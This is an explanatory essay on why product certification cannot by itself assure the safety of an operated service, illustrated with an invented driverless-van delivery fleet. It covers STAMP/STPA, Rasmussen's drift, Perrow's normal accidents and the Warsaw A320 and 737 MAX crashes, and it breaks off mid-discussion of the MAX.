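# Product certification and socio-technical safety: what specifying a product can and cannot do about operators and companies

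## What a product certificate says and what it leaves to the operator

Product certification is a formal finding that a product, such as an aircraft type, a road vehicle or a medical device, meets a set of requirements. Depending on the industry, a government regulator, an independent body or the maker itself makes the finding. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes the finding as legal rather than scientific, because an assessor compares the product with the rules in force, whatever their merits.

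The assessor works from a specification, a written statement of what the product must do, what it must not do and under which conditions. Verification checks that the product meets its specification. Requirements validation checks that a product meeting the specification would avoid the harms that worried the people who wrote it. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, drew much the same distinction, while noting that engineers had never agreed on one. A specification might, for example, require a driverless van to stop within thirty centimetres of the kerb, which engineers can verify with a tape measure. That measurement can't show whether a van stopped there would block the exit of a fire station, which is a matter for requirements validation. If the specification doesn't require the van to keep such exits clear, it has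 what Koopman and colleagues call a requirements gap, meaning that nobody required the system to do the right thing.

The operator is the company that runs the product in service, such as an airline, a hospital or a delivery firm, and its fleet is all the units of the product that it runs. The conditions of use are place, hours, workload, staffing and maintenance, and the operator decides many of them. The product forms a socio-technical system together with the people, companies, rules and regulators that shape how it is used. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), drawing on long experience with safety-critical systems, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that one recurring cause of failure is engineers drawing the boundary around the equipment and leaving out the wider system that delivers the service.

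### Three forms of certification

In civil aviation, a government approves the design. The US rules, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), define a "product" as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore certifies flight software only as part of a specific aircraft, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out. The applicant submits drawings, specifications, test reports and calculations, shows that the design complies with every applicable requirement and signs a statement to that effect. The FAA examines the design and can make any inspection or test it needs. It must find that the design meets the requirements and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for the category in which the applicant wants it certified. If the existing standards don't cover a novel feature, the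 FAA writes special conditions for it.

A type certificate covers a design. The textbook *Airworthiness* explains that flying the aircraft requires a separate airworthiness certificate, and that an airline also needs an operator licence. The reporting rules similarly separate the product from its use. Under the eCFR provisions, the holder of a type certificate must report engine failures, certain fires and other listed defects to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred, unless it attributes them to improper maintenance or use.

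The European Union approves cars, vans and lorries in a similar way. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a national authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the technical requirements, and it can designate laboratories to carry out the tests. Koopman and colleagues, describing the procedure under an earlier directive, explain that a single production vehicle represents the whole type. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it produces, declaring that the vehicle matches the approved type.

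For many medical devices, the finding comes from an independent body. European Union law sorts devices into four risk classes by intended purpose and inherent risk. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need assessment by a "notified body", according to EUPATI's training text *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*. The notified body usually audits the maker's quality management system and, depending on the device, reviews the technical files on safety and performance. The maker may choose any notified body in the Union, but may fix the CE mark to the device and put it on sale only after the assessment. This process covers an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, but not how many pumps one nurse watches on a night shift.

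Under *49 USC 30115*, American car makers themselves certify that each vehicle complies with the federal safety standards, and they attach a permanent label to it. A maker may not certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which administers the standards, does not approve vehicles, though it has run a compliance-testing programme since 1968. NHTSA describes the standards as a minimum threshold of performance. US law calls the maker's statement certification, but it would not count under Fisher and colleagues' definition, which requires a determination by an independent body.

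These arrangements differ in who makes the finding and in how much evidence an outsider sees before the first sale, but the FAA, the notified body and the car maker all judge a product. Some regimes also examine the organisation that makes it, as the notified body does when it audits quality management. The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, go further. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), makers must have audited safety management systems, meaning documented procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring their own risks, over the whole life of the driving system. They must also monitor their vehicles in service and report on how they perform. The regulation is not yet final everywhere. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), countries in the underlying agreement have until the end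 of January 2027 to object, and the text fails if more than a fifth do. The duties that UN News describes fall on the manufacturer, and its account does not mention a separate company that buys the vehicles and runs a service with them.

### From hazard analysis to certificate

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering that precedes the finding into eight steps, using an aircraft autopilot as their example. For a driverless van, the steps would be roughly as follows.

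1. The team describes the environment: streets, weather, other road users, the sensors and how often they fail. The description includes the people who work with the van, among them the remote assistants, who advise it from a distance when it sends a request for help.
2. The team states what the van should achieve in that environment, for instance carrying parcels from a depot to an address.
3. In the hazard analysis, the team looks for circumstances in which the environment and the van's task could together lead to harm. A van at a standstill in a live traffic lane is one.
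4. The team writes safety requirements, which constrain the van's behaviour and limit the acceptable rate of failures. The van must, say, leave the traffic lane before it stops.
5. In requirements validation, the team checks that the safety requirements remove or reduce every hazard on the list. Remedies can create hazards of their own, so the team repeats the work until the list settles.
6. Engineers set down how the van will work inside, and report any new hazard they notice on the way.
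7. They build the van and verify, through testing, code review and analysis, that the design and the finished vehicle satisfy the safety requirements.
8. They assemble an assurance case, a structured argument with its evidence, to show that all of this is enough. Whoever decides on approval can then challenge it.

The team makes assumptions about use at the start, when it describes the environment, and the later steps depend on them. Suppose it assumes that a remote assistant answers within thirty seconds. In the hazard analysis, it then treats a van waiting in a narrow street as a brief nuisance, and it writes safety requirements that allow the wait. The tests confirm that the van stops, switches on its hazard lights and sends its request. Those results remain true even if the operator later employs so few assistants that an answer takes ten minutes, which makes the description of the environment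 false.

Aviation experience suggests that these early steps deserve the most suspicion. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that all failures go back to requirements validation, sometimes with faults in the earlier steps or in the organisations behind them. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the safety work had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. This sweeping claim comes from an industry with long practice in verification and trained crews at the controls, so it does not fully apply to a driverless van. Bloomfield and Rushby consider verification difficult too when a system relies on machine learning, because engineers lack strong knowledge of how the system will operate in any particular instance. A van with such a system could pass its tests and still have a flaw that they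 missed, even if every assumption about its use were correct.

### A delivery company with 1,000 driverless vans

An invented company illustrates the division between product and operator. It buys 1,000 driverless vans of one type to deliver groceries and parcels in a large city. The vans hold a type-approval under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers, among other uses, driverless vehicles that carry goods within a predefined area. A fleet of this size is legally possible today, since the European Union has capped such types at 1,500 registrations a year. In 2026 it moved to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking.

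Under the European Commission's regulation, the maker sets the operational design domain, the conditions for which it designed the driving system. These include road category, rain, fog, light, time of day and, where it applies, geographical area. The van must detect when it is about to leave those conditions and stop safely when it reaches their limits. In such a stop, it must aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, except in a severe failure. The authority or its laboratory also assesses how the van steers, detects other road users and responds to them. But the regulation's definition of the driving task excludes "strategic functions such as trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints", which are the daily business of a delivery company.

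| Matter | What the certificate fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Braking, steering, sensing, response to other road users | How many orders to accept and how tightly to schedule them |
| Place | Permitted area and roads, weather, light | Which of the permitted streets to use, and where vans stop to unload |
| Remote help | Whether the van needs a remote assistant, and when it sends a request | How many assistants work on each shift |
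| Maintenance | The checks and servicing rules in the maker's manual | Whether to service more often than the manual requires, and how many mechanics to employ |
| Expansion | Nothing, though the law caps yearly registrations of the type | How quickly to go from 10 vans to 1,000 |

The division between the two right-hand columns is less clear than the table suggests, especially for maintenance and remote help. The maker must write an operating manual, partly for the company's use, and the manual forms an annex to the type-approval certificate. It must cover maintenance, operational restrictions such as speed limits, and measures such as the use of a remote operator, so the certificate does include instructions about use. But a servicing interval in the manual does not ensure that the depot has a mechanic to do the work. The European Commission's rules on the manual's contents also don't require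 a ratio of assistants to vans, though a maker could include one. The conditions that the rules require the van to recognise are, broadly, ones it can sense or look up on a map, and they don't include the number of requests waiting for an assistant.

Regulators can draw the line between product and operator elsewhere. The European regulation leaves member states free to make their own rules on the safety of operation. For Britain, HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report commissioned by the Department for Transport, proposes adding a "target operating domain" to the operational design domain. It would name the actual streets of the deployment, since the operator may not use the vehicle as its designers intended. Under this proposal, a van tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not be approved for a route in Milton Keynes. The operator would also submit its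 own safety case, a structured argument that the service is acceptably safe, covering hazards on the route and how repairs are managed. HORIBA MIRA thought the maker and the operator were likely to be the same firm in early commercial services, but each role would still require its own safety case.

The delivery company and anyone who regulates it face two questions. Can the service as a whole be unsafe even if all 1,000 vans meet their specification? Can any certification regime, however detailed the specification, constrain the choices in the right-hand column of the table? The second question has no obvious answer, because a specification can constrain more of how a business operates than the European one does. For instance, a maker could design vans that stay in the depot whenever too few assistants are on duty.

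## Why safety is said to belong to the whole system

All 1,000 vans in the invented fleet could meet their specification while the delivery service remained unsafe. Engineers in system safety, a field that studies how accidents arise in large technical systems and the organisations that run them, have long argued this about aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants. Their argument comes down to four premises:

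1. Harm depends on how the product behaves and on its conditions of use.
2. A certificate covers the product only under the conditions that the specification assumes.
3. The operator chooses many of the actual conditions later, once the product is in service.
4. Pressure to save money and effort pushes those choices towards the limits of the assumed conditions, and sometimes beyond them.

It follows that a certificate alone cannot assure safety.

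The argument also has a formal version. Let x be the product's behaviour and u the conditions of use at a given moment, such as the streets, the weather, the workload and the number of remote assistants on shift. U is the set of conditions that the specification assumes. R(x, u) is the risk, counted for instance in injuries per million hours of operation, and r is the limit that the regulator accepts. A sound certificate supports one statement:

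For every u in U, R(x, u) < r.

That statement doesn't guarantee that u stays inside U. If the company lets the wait for an assistant grow from the assumed thirty seconds to ten minutes, u is outside U, and the statement is still true. Outside U, the risk may be above or below r. The certificate therefore gives no grounds for calling the service safe, though this doesn't prove that the service is dangerous.

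Short spells outside U can raise the overall risk considerably. Suppose a service spends a share p of its hours outside U, at an average risk of R_out. Its overall risk is then below (1 − p) × r + p × R_out. With invented figures of one injury per million hours for r, fifty for R_out and 4% for p, the ceiling is 0.96 + 2.00, or about three injuries per million hours, which is three times the accepted limit. The maker's tests concern r, but the operator largely controls p, and often nobody has measured R_out.

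The premise about money and effort is an empirical claim. The logical gap exists without it, but the premise determines how much the gap matters in practice. If most operators stayed well inside the assumed conditions, a regulator could treat departures as rare exceptions.

The width of U matters too. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives an example of a product with a very wide U in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). A high-power electrical outlet sits behind a door, and the circuit runs through the door so that opening it cuts the power. Unless the owner tampers with the door, almost nothing they do would let someone touch a live outlet.

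Vehicles depend heavily on their surroundings. *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) compares the rules for Britain's smart motorways with those for automated lane-keeping systems. On a smart motorway, a red X above a lane means that vehicles must not use it. The lane-keeping rules at the time didn't address such signs or require a car to be able to change lanes, so a compliant car could carry on along a closed lane. The paper warns that a "vehicle-centric" approach may be inadequate, and it analyses management and governance alongside the technology.

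### Reliability and safety

*Engineering a Safer World* opens its case by rejecting a common assumption among engineers, that accidents won't happen if nothing fails. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A component that meets its requirements has not failed, even if those requirements are wrong.

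Leveson's example of reliability without safety is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The software followed its requirements by treating the signals as a sign of touchdown, and it shut off the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and software both worked as specified. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, rather than a component failure accident, in which something breaks.

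A system can also be safe without being reliable. Old railway signals used weights so that the arm dropped to the "stop" position if the cable broke. The signal had failed, but trains stopped safely. People can also prevent an accident by being unreliable, when they ignore a prescribed procedure that would cause one. Safety and reliability can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but at a higher pressure, so a rupture may do more damage.

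A claim of reliability, like the statement a certificate supports, describes how a product performs "under given conditions". Leveson notes that if a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, nobody would say that the brakes had failed. They worked as designed, but in circumstances they were not designed for, which neither a reliability claim nor a certificate covers.

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides that predates the book, Leveson concludes that nobody can certify software as safe in isolation, because software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. American aviation rules already treat flight software this way. The four-premise argument applies the same reasoning one level up, to an aircraft as part of an airline or a van as part of a delivery company.

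Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that current certification processes assume that losses come from component failures. That is too sweeping, since the steps that Bloomfield and Rushby describe include hazard analysis and requirements validation. It is still disputed whether the usual methods of finding missing requirements cover staffing, budgets and management.

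### Leveson's accident model

Leveson built her method on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a loss of control. The older models she criticises describe a chain of failures, each causing the next, and their users try to break the chain. An engineer who uses STAMP asks which limits on the system's behaviour would have prevented the accident, who or what was supposed to enforce them, and why the enforcement failed.

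Those limits are the safety constraints, such as "two aircraft must never come closer than the minimum separation". Engineers can enforce a constraint through physical design, as with the outlet behind the door, and companies can enforce one through procedures. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, also count government regulation, insurance, the courts and self-interest as controls.

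The safety control structure is the layers that enforce safety, from legislatures and regulators through company managers to the people and software that run the equipment. Instructions and resources go down, and reports come back up. *Engineering a Safer World* draws two of these structures, one for developing a product and one for operating it. An aircraft maker may control only development, so it must tell its customers which operating conditions its safety analysis assumed (U in the terms used above), and the customers must report how the aircraft performs. Telling customers what U is doesn't oblige them to stay inside it.

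Any controller in the structure, whether a thermostat or a chief executive, needs four things:

- a goal, which for safety means the constraints it has to enforce;
- a means of action that affects the process below it;
- feedback about the state of that process;
- a model of the process, which for a person means a mental picture of how it works and what state it is in.

Leveson argues that accidents often happen when a controller's model of a process no longer matches the process itself. The Mars lander's software, for example, wrongly registered that the spacecraft was on the ground. The same applies to managers. The head of an oil refinery needs to know how well staff maintain the safety equipment and follow the safety rules. An inaccurate model leads to unsafe control actions, which Leveson sorts into four kinds: giving an unsafe command, failing to give a necessary one, giving one too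 early or too late, and stopping too soon or continuing too long.

The *STPA Handbook* turns the model into a method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), with four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure. Third, they ask how each control action in it could become unsafe. Fourth, they look for possible causes, such as missing feedback, a design error or an instruction that nobody carried out.

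### The delivery company as a control structure

For the invented company, the structure would look roughly like this. The European Union and national authorities set rules for the vans and the roads. The company's board sets a budget and growth targets. An operations director reports to the board and decides how many orders to accept and how many remote assistants to put on each shift. Dispatch software assigns the orders to vans, and shift managers supervise the assistants. The assistants advise the vans, which drive through streets full of people who belong to none of these layers. Requests for help, delivery records, incident reports and accounts travel upwards. The maker, which is outside this hierarchy, supplies the operating manual, including the assumption that an assistant answers within thirty seconds, and should receive reports of problems in return.

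The analysis starts with a loss, which here is the death or injury of a person. The *STPA Handbook* defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. One hazard for this service is a van blocking a street that emergency vehicles need. Usually this only annoys people, but someone may die if an ambulance is behind the van. Analysts invert the hazard to get the constraint that vans must not block streets that emergency vehicles need.

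Suppose the analysts now examine the operations director's decisions about orders and staffing.

| Kind of unsafe control action | What the director might do |
|---|---|
| Giving an unsafe command | Accept more evening orders than the assistants on shift can support |
| Not giving a necessary command | Leave the order limit unchanged when three assistants are off sick |
| Acting too early or too late | Add assistants at seven for a rush that starts at five |
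| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Lift a temporary limit on orders while vans are still waiting for help |

Accepting too many evening orders is the simplest case to work through. Suppose the vans send 250 requests for help an hour and each takes an assistant three minutes. Each assistant can handle twenty an hour, so the twelve on shift can handle 240, and the queue grows by ten vans an hour. After four hours, forty vans are waiting, and the next van to request help will wait ten minutes, possibly in a narrow street.

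The director may not know this is happening. Perhaps the weekly report shows parcels delivered, cost per parcel and the average wait over the whole week, which hides the long evening waits because the quiet nights bring the average down. The director has a goal and a means of action, but the feedback is poor and the mental picture is wrong. Or the director may never have seen the thirty-second figure, because the manual went to the engineers at the depot. Either way, the vans have behaved as specified, the assistants have worked at their usual pace and the director has kept to the budget.

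The analysis yields a new constraint: the company must not accept more orders than the assistants on shift can support within thirty seconds per request. The European type-approval doesn't impose it.

### How work drifts towards the limit

Decisions like the director's tend to go in the same direction, though this one could be a single mistake. Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explained why in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails financially, and beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable to the staff. Beyond the third, the boundary of acceptable performance, people may lose control of the process and have an accident.

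People have a good deal of freedom inside the space. Rules can't settle every detail of a job, and staff rarely follow them to the letter, which is why civil servants can disrupt their offices by following every rule exactly. People try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Management pushes for lower costs, away from financial failure, and staff look for ways to save effort, away from overload. These two steady pressures move the work towards the third boundary.

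This movement is hard to notice when a system has several safeguards against the same accident, because neglecting one of them has no visible effect. How close one department can safely go to the boundary also depends on what the others have done. At the delivery company, the sales team might promise delivery within an hour, the finance team might leave three assistants' posts vacant, and the depot might clean the vans' sensors every two weeks instead of every week. Each change saves money, and none causes an accident by itself. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that accidents usually come some time after the cuts that make them likely. In the meantime, managers conclude that the cuts did no harm and make more.

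Rasmussen based this view partly on court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and the Zeebrugge ferry. In his reading, whole organisations had moved towards an accident under competitive pressure, until some ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour set it off. The disasters were not caused by independent errors that happened to coincide. Had that person acted differently, something else would probably have set the accident off later.

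Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns counter the pressure on costs only while someone keeps them going. He thought the most promising remedy was to identify the boundary of safe operation explicitly, show it to the people doing the work and let them learn to handle situations close to it. The delivery company, for example, might show current waiting times to the person who accepts the orders.

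Because he started from disasters, his evidence leaves out companies that faced the same pressure but didn't drift, or that drifted and then corrected themselves. The court reports support the claim that drift happens and can kill people, but they can't show how common it is.

Sociologists who study what they call high reliability organisations point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which they say do dangerous work with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that these cases are unusual, because safety is the main purpose of air traffic control and a carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights in bad weather. They add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. A company that earns its money from deliveries has stronger reasons to keep operating, so these examples give only limited reassurance about its safety.

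### Perrow's claim that some accidents are unavoidable

According to Dulac and colleagues, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant that two features make a system prone to accidents. The first is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where a change in one part rapidly affects many others. Perrow called some accidents in systems with both features "normal" because nobody can foresee or prevent them all. He argued that adding safety devices doesn't help because it makes the system more complex, and he concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

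If Perrow is right, an operator could stay inside U and still have an accident that no analysis had foreseen. For the most complex systems, nobody could then properly establish the certificate's claim that risk stays below r for every u in U.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two features but call his conclusion too pessimistic. They say he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (adding spare parts and backup systems), and they agree that it adds complexity and can even cause accidents. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the design, loosen the links between parts or fit interlocks that prevent unsafe combinations, and these measures often reduce complexity. Engineers can also limit the damage from accidents they did not foresee; for example, a ship can carry lifeboats whatever might sink it.

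This is a good answer to the claim that safety measures always add complexity, but a less complete answer to the claim that accidents are unavoidable. Dulac and colleagues concede that companies choose complex, tightly coupled designs because these often give more functions and greater efficiency. A looser design can usually achieve the same basic goals, but somebody has to accept fewer functions or less efficiency. They say engineers can inform the decision about how much risk to accept in return for these benefits, but can't settle it. The pressure that Rasmussen described therefore makes this remedy for Perrow's problem harder to adopt.

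### Whether other pressures keep operators inside the limits

A company also has selfish reasons to be careful. If one of its vans kills a child, it may lose customers, face a lawsuit and pay more for insurance. The *STPA Handbook* lists insurance, the courts and self-interest among the social controls. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson adds that safety doesn't necessarily require government regulation. She writes that it would be much better for company management to take responsibility, with government stepping in where companies are unwilling or unable.

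Neither Rasmussen nor Leveson measures how strong these counter-pressures are, but both give examples of them weakening. Drawing on accidents to supertankers and ferries, Rasmussen reports that competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s had neutralised ship insurers and national administrations. He also reports that shipowners influenced the classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships. Leveson cites one explanation of the 2009 financial crisis, that investment banks lost an internal restraint when they went public because the people taking the risks passed them on to shareholders.

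Liability and reputation mostly affect a company after someone has been hurt, whereas drift can go on for years without an accident. An insurer that sets its premiums by past claims will see the same clean record that reassures the managers, but one that inspected staffing and waiting times could notice the drift earlier. So the premise about cost pressure holds as a tendency, strongest where competition is fierce and the warning signs are hard to see. Somebody would have to check whether it holds for a particular industry.

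### How good the evidence for STAMP is

The four-premise argument doesn't depend on STAMP, so someone could accept the argument and still find the method unhelpful. STAMP is hard to refute as an explanation of past accidents. Leveson holds that losses occur only because safety constraints were not enforced, and after any accident an analyst can name a constraint that would have prevented it. The test of the method is therefore whether, before an accident, it helps analysts find hazards that other methods miss, at a reasonable cost.

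In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson describes the comparison she considers the most scientific so far. Jamal and colleagues (2022) compared STPA with HAZOP, the hazard and operability study common in the process industry, on a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant and considers deviations from normal operation, such as a pipe with no flow. An experienced team had done this before the plant opened and generated 436 actions, but it missed the need for a valve to cut off the supply of seal gas when another unit shut down. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

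A separate team that didn't know about the fire then applied STPA, using only information from before the plant opened, and identified the causes of the incident and the corrective actions. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Both methods found ordinary physical problems such as a blocked valve, but according to Leveson, HAZOP gave too little attention to missing logic in the automation, conflicting commands from different controllers and untested assumptions about operator behavior.

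These results are impressive, but they come from a single plant. The STPA analysis was done after the fire, and if the researchers chose the plant because of the fire, they chose a case where HAZOP had already failed. A fairer test would use several plants, chosen before anyone knew what would go wrong. Leveson also doesn't report how many recommendations the STPA team made, to compare with the 436. She is not neutral, since she created STAMP, and John Thomas, her co-author on the *STPA Handbook*, appears to have co-written the study.

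Her earlier slides report two more trials. A joint project with the Japanese space agency compared STPA with fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures) on an unmanned cargo spacecraft, and the slides list some problems that only STPA identified. In the other trial, analysts examined an American missile defence system for ways in which it might launch by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. Whether the delay was justified depends on how likely the scenarios were, and the slides give no probabilities.

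A full analysis covers every level of a company and every instruction that passes between them, so it is reasonable to worry about the labour involved. Leveson answers that comparisons in other industries found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, particularly once the analysts had training and experience. But she gives no figures and says that its cost has yet to be compared with that of HAZOP. She concedes that very few scientific comparisons exist at all, and complains that many published comparisons put inexperienced STPA teams against HAZOP experts or used very simple examples. That may well be unfair to STPA, though it also suggests that a company can't expect good results from beginners.

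In her slides, Leveson dismisses argument-based safety cases, like the one at the end of Bloomfield and Rushby's process, because there is "almost no evidence" that they work. She adds that people who set out to argue that something is safe will always find evidence for it. The support for her own approach, STAMP, is also modest by that standard. It consists of many case studies and a few comparisons, mostly reported by people who helped develop STAMP.

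### Who is responsible when the whole system is at fault

Explaining an accident by the whole system might excuse everyone involved. This objection matters most where software helps make the decisions, because a company can then blame the software as well as the system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) answers the objection while applying seven lessons from Leveson's book to AI. Four of the lessons repeat points made above: reliable parts don't guarantee safety, nor does reliable software, chains of events explain accidents poorly, and systems tend to move towards higher risk, which good design can prevent and monitoring can detect. A fifth is that probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk. The other two are that "blame is the enemy of safety" and that operators' errors are products of their work environment.

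Dobbe's example of a system without adequate control is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Of the four things a controller needs, he finds that the officials had only the ability to act. They acted on illegitimate inputs, did not understand what a false accusation would do to a family and had no safeguards to enforce. The diagnosis shows that Leveson's scheme works outside engineering. It also shows why the objection matters, because a family that has lost its home may want to know which official or minister was answerable.

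Dobbe replies briefly that it is a misinterpretation to think system safety diverts accountability from people, and that the field has produced better ways to organise individual responsibility, especially in aviation and healthcare. In support, he cites a paper that Leveson co-wrote. But STAMP itself provides a better defence. Its users must assign every constraint to somebody, and they count an unassigned one as a flaw in the control structure. At the delivery company, the analysis would establish before any accident that the operations director is accountable for keeping orders in line with staffing.

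Blaming an individual can also obscure responsibility. After a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 airliner in 1972, the maker blamed a baggage handler and left the basic design flaw in place. Less than two years later, the same kind of failure killed 346 people. The risk that Dobbe's critics see is real when a court has to decide who pays after an accident, and courts still need their own rules about duty and fault. Leveson designed her model for a different purpose. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the paper that introduced STAMP, she wrote that the most effective models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers to learn.

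### What a certificate still contributes

Product certification is still useful. Components still fail, and a van with poor brakes is dangerous however many assistants are on duty. Testing and inspection catch many faults before anyone gets hurt. Without a well-founded certificate, even a careful operator would not know the conditions in which it could rely on the product.

The work behind a certificate also produces a list of assumptions that an operator or regulator can monitor. Leveson has proposed warning indicators based on these assumptions. She argues that most accidents follow a change that makes one of the design's assumptions false, so people should record the assumptions during the hazard analysis and then check whether they still hold. For the delivery company, one indicator would be the share of requests each hour that assistants answer within thirty seconds. The thirty-second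 figure comes from the maker's analysis, but someone inside or outside the company has to track the share and needs the authority to stop new orders when it falls.

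## Accidents in which working equipment was not enough

If the four-premise argument is right, there should be accidents in which the equipment did what its specification required and people died anyway. Official investigators have described several such accidents. The four cases here come from aviation, shipping and road transport, and support different premises. Nobody had certified the driving system in the last case.

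### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. It ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 kilometres per hour) and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Of the 70 people on board, the captain in command and one passenger died.

An airliner has three ways of slowing down on a runway. Ground spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, destroy lift so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers and reversers can be deadly in the air: in 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's designers therefore made these devices depend on signs that the aircraft had landed. The conditions appear in the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's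 *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994):

- The spoilers opened if each main landing gear leg carried at least 6,300 kilograms, enough to compress its shock absorber, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers opened only if both legs carried that weight.
- The wheel brakes worked once the wheels on both legs were turning fast enough.

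The equipment followed these rules. The pilot had banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right leg touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. He tried the brakes at once, got no response and asked his colleague to help. The aircraft was still moving so fast that its wings carried much of its weight, and the left leg did not register contact until nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers were fully open two seconds later, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that. The crew could not override the lock on either device.

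The crew had also made mistakes. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 in such conditions, but Airbus's allowed only 15. The tower had given them a moderate wind from ahead and to the right, but a storm front crossing the airport had made this information out of date. They touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, against a limit of 10. A cockpit display showed the tailwind, but neither pilot acted on it, although they could still have abandoned the landing. Lufthansa had contributed too, because its landing tables gave crews no way to work out how much more runway the extra speed would need.

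The Main Commission named the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions" as the cause. It added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes and that the manual had contained too little information about landing distances. It recommended that Lufthansa correct the manual and that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

Judging by the commission's figures, either a better landing or different braking logic would probably have prevented the accident. According to the manual, an A320 landing with a 10-knot tailwind on 6 millimetres of water needed 1,964 metres, even without reversers. A landing within the limits would therefore have left more than 800 metres of runway to spare. The aircraft was travelling at about 87 metres per second when it first touched the runway, and it later slowed by an average of 2.1 metres per second squared. Stopping from that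 speed at that rate takes roughly 1,800 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). If braking had started at first contact and been as effective as it was later, the aircraft would probably have stopped just before the end of the runway.

The accident supports the premise that a certificate covers a product only under assumed conditions. The braking logic was safe if the aircraft's weight settled on both main landing gear legs soon after touchdown. The tailwind limit helped make that likely, but the crew landed outside it. The commission reported no pressure from Lufthansa to land on time or save fuel, so the accident doesn't support the premise about money.

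### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. NBC Bay Area reported that the crashes killed all 346 people on board and that the model was grounded worldwide for 20 months.

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was flight control software. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when it was already high. MCAS was meant to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

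On both flights that sensor failed, giving a reading far above the true angle, but the software worked as specified. It pushed the nose down, stopped when the pilots used the switch to correct it, and pushed again five seconds after they let go. The Lion Air captain countered it more than twenty times.

Boeing's engineers had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a known emergency, a "runaway stabiliser", and quickly cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They therefore rated the hazard below "catastrophic", the level at which the rules require that no single fault can cause it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed this assumption in 2019 and found that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator with the unwanted nose-down movement alone, without the alarms that a false reading also sets off. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's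 own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

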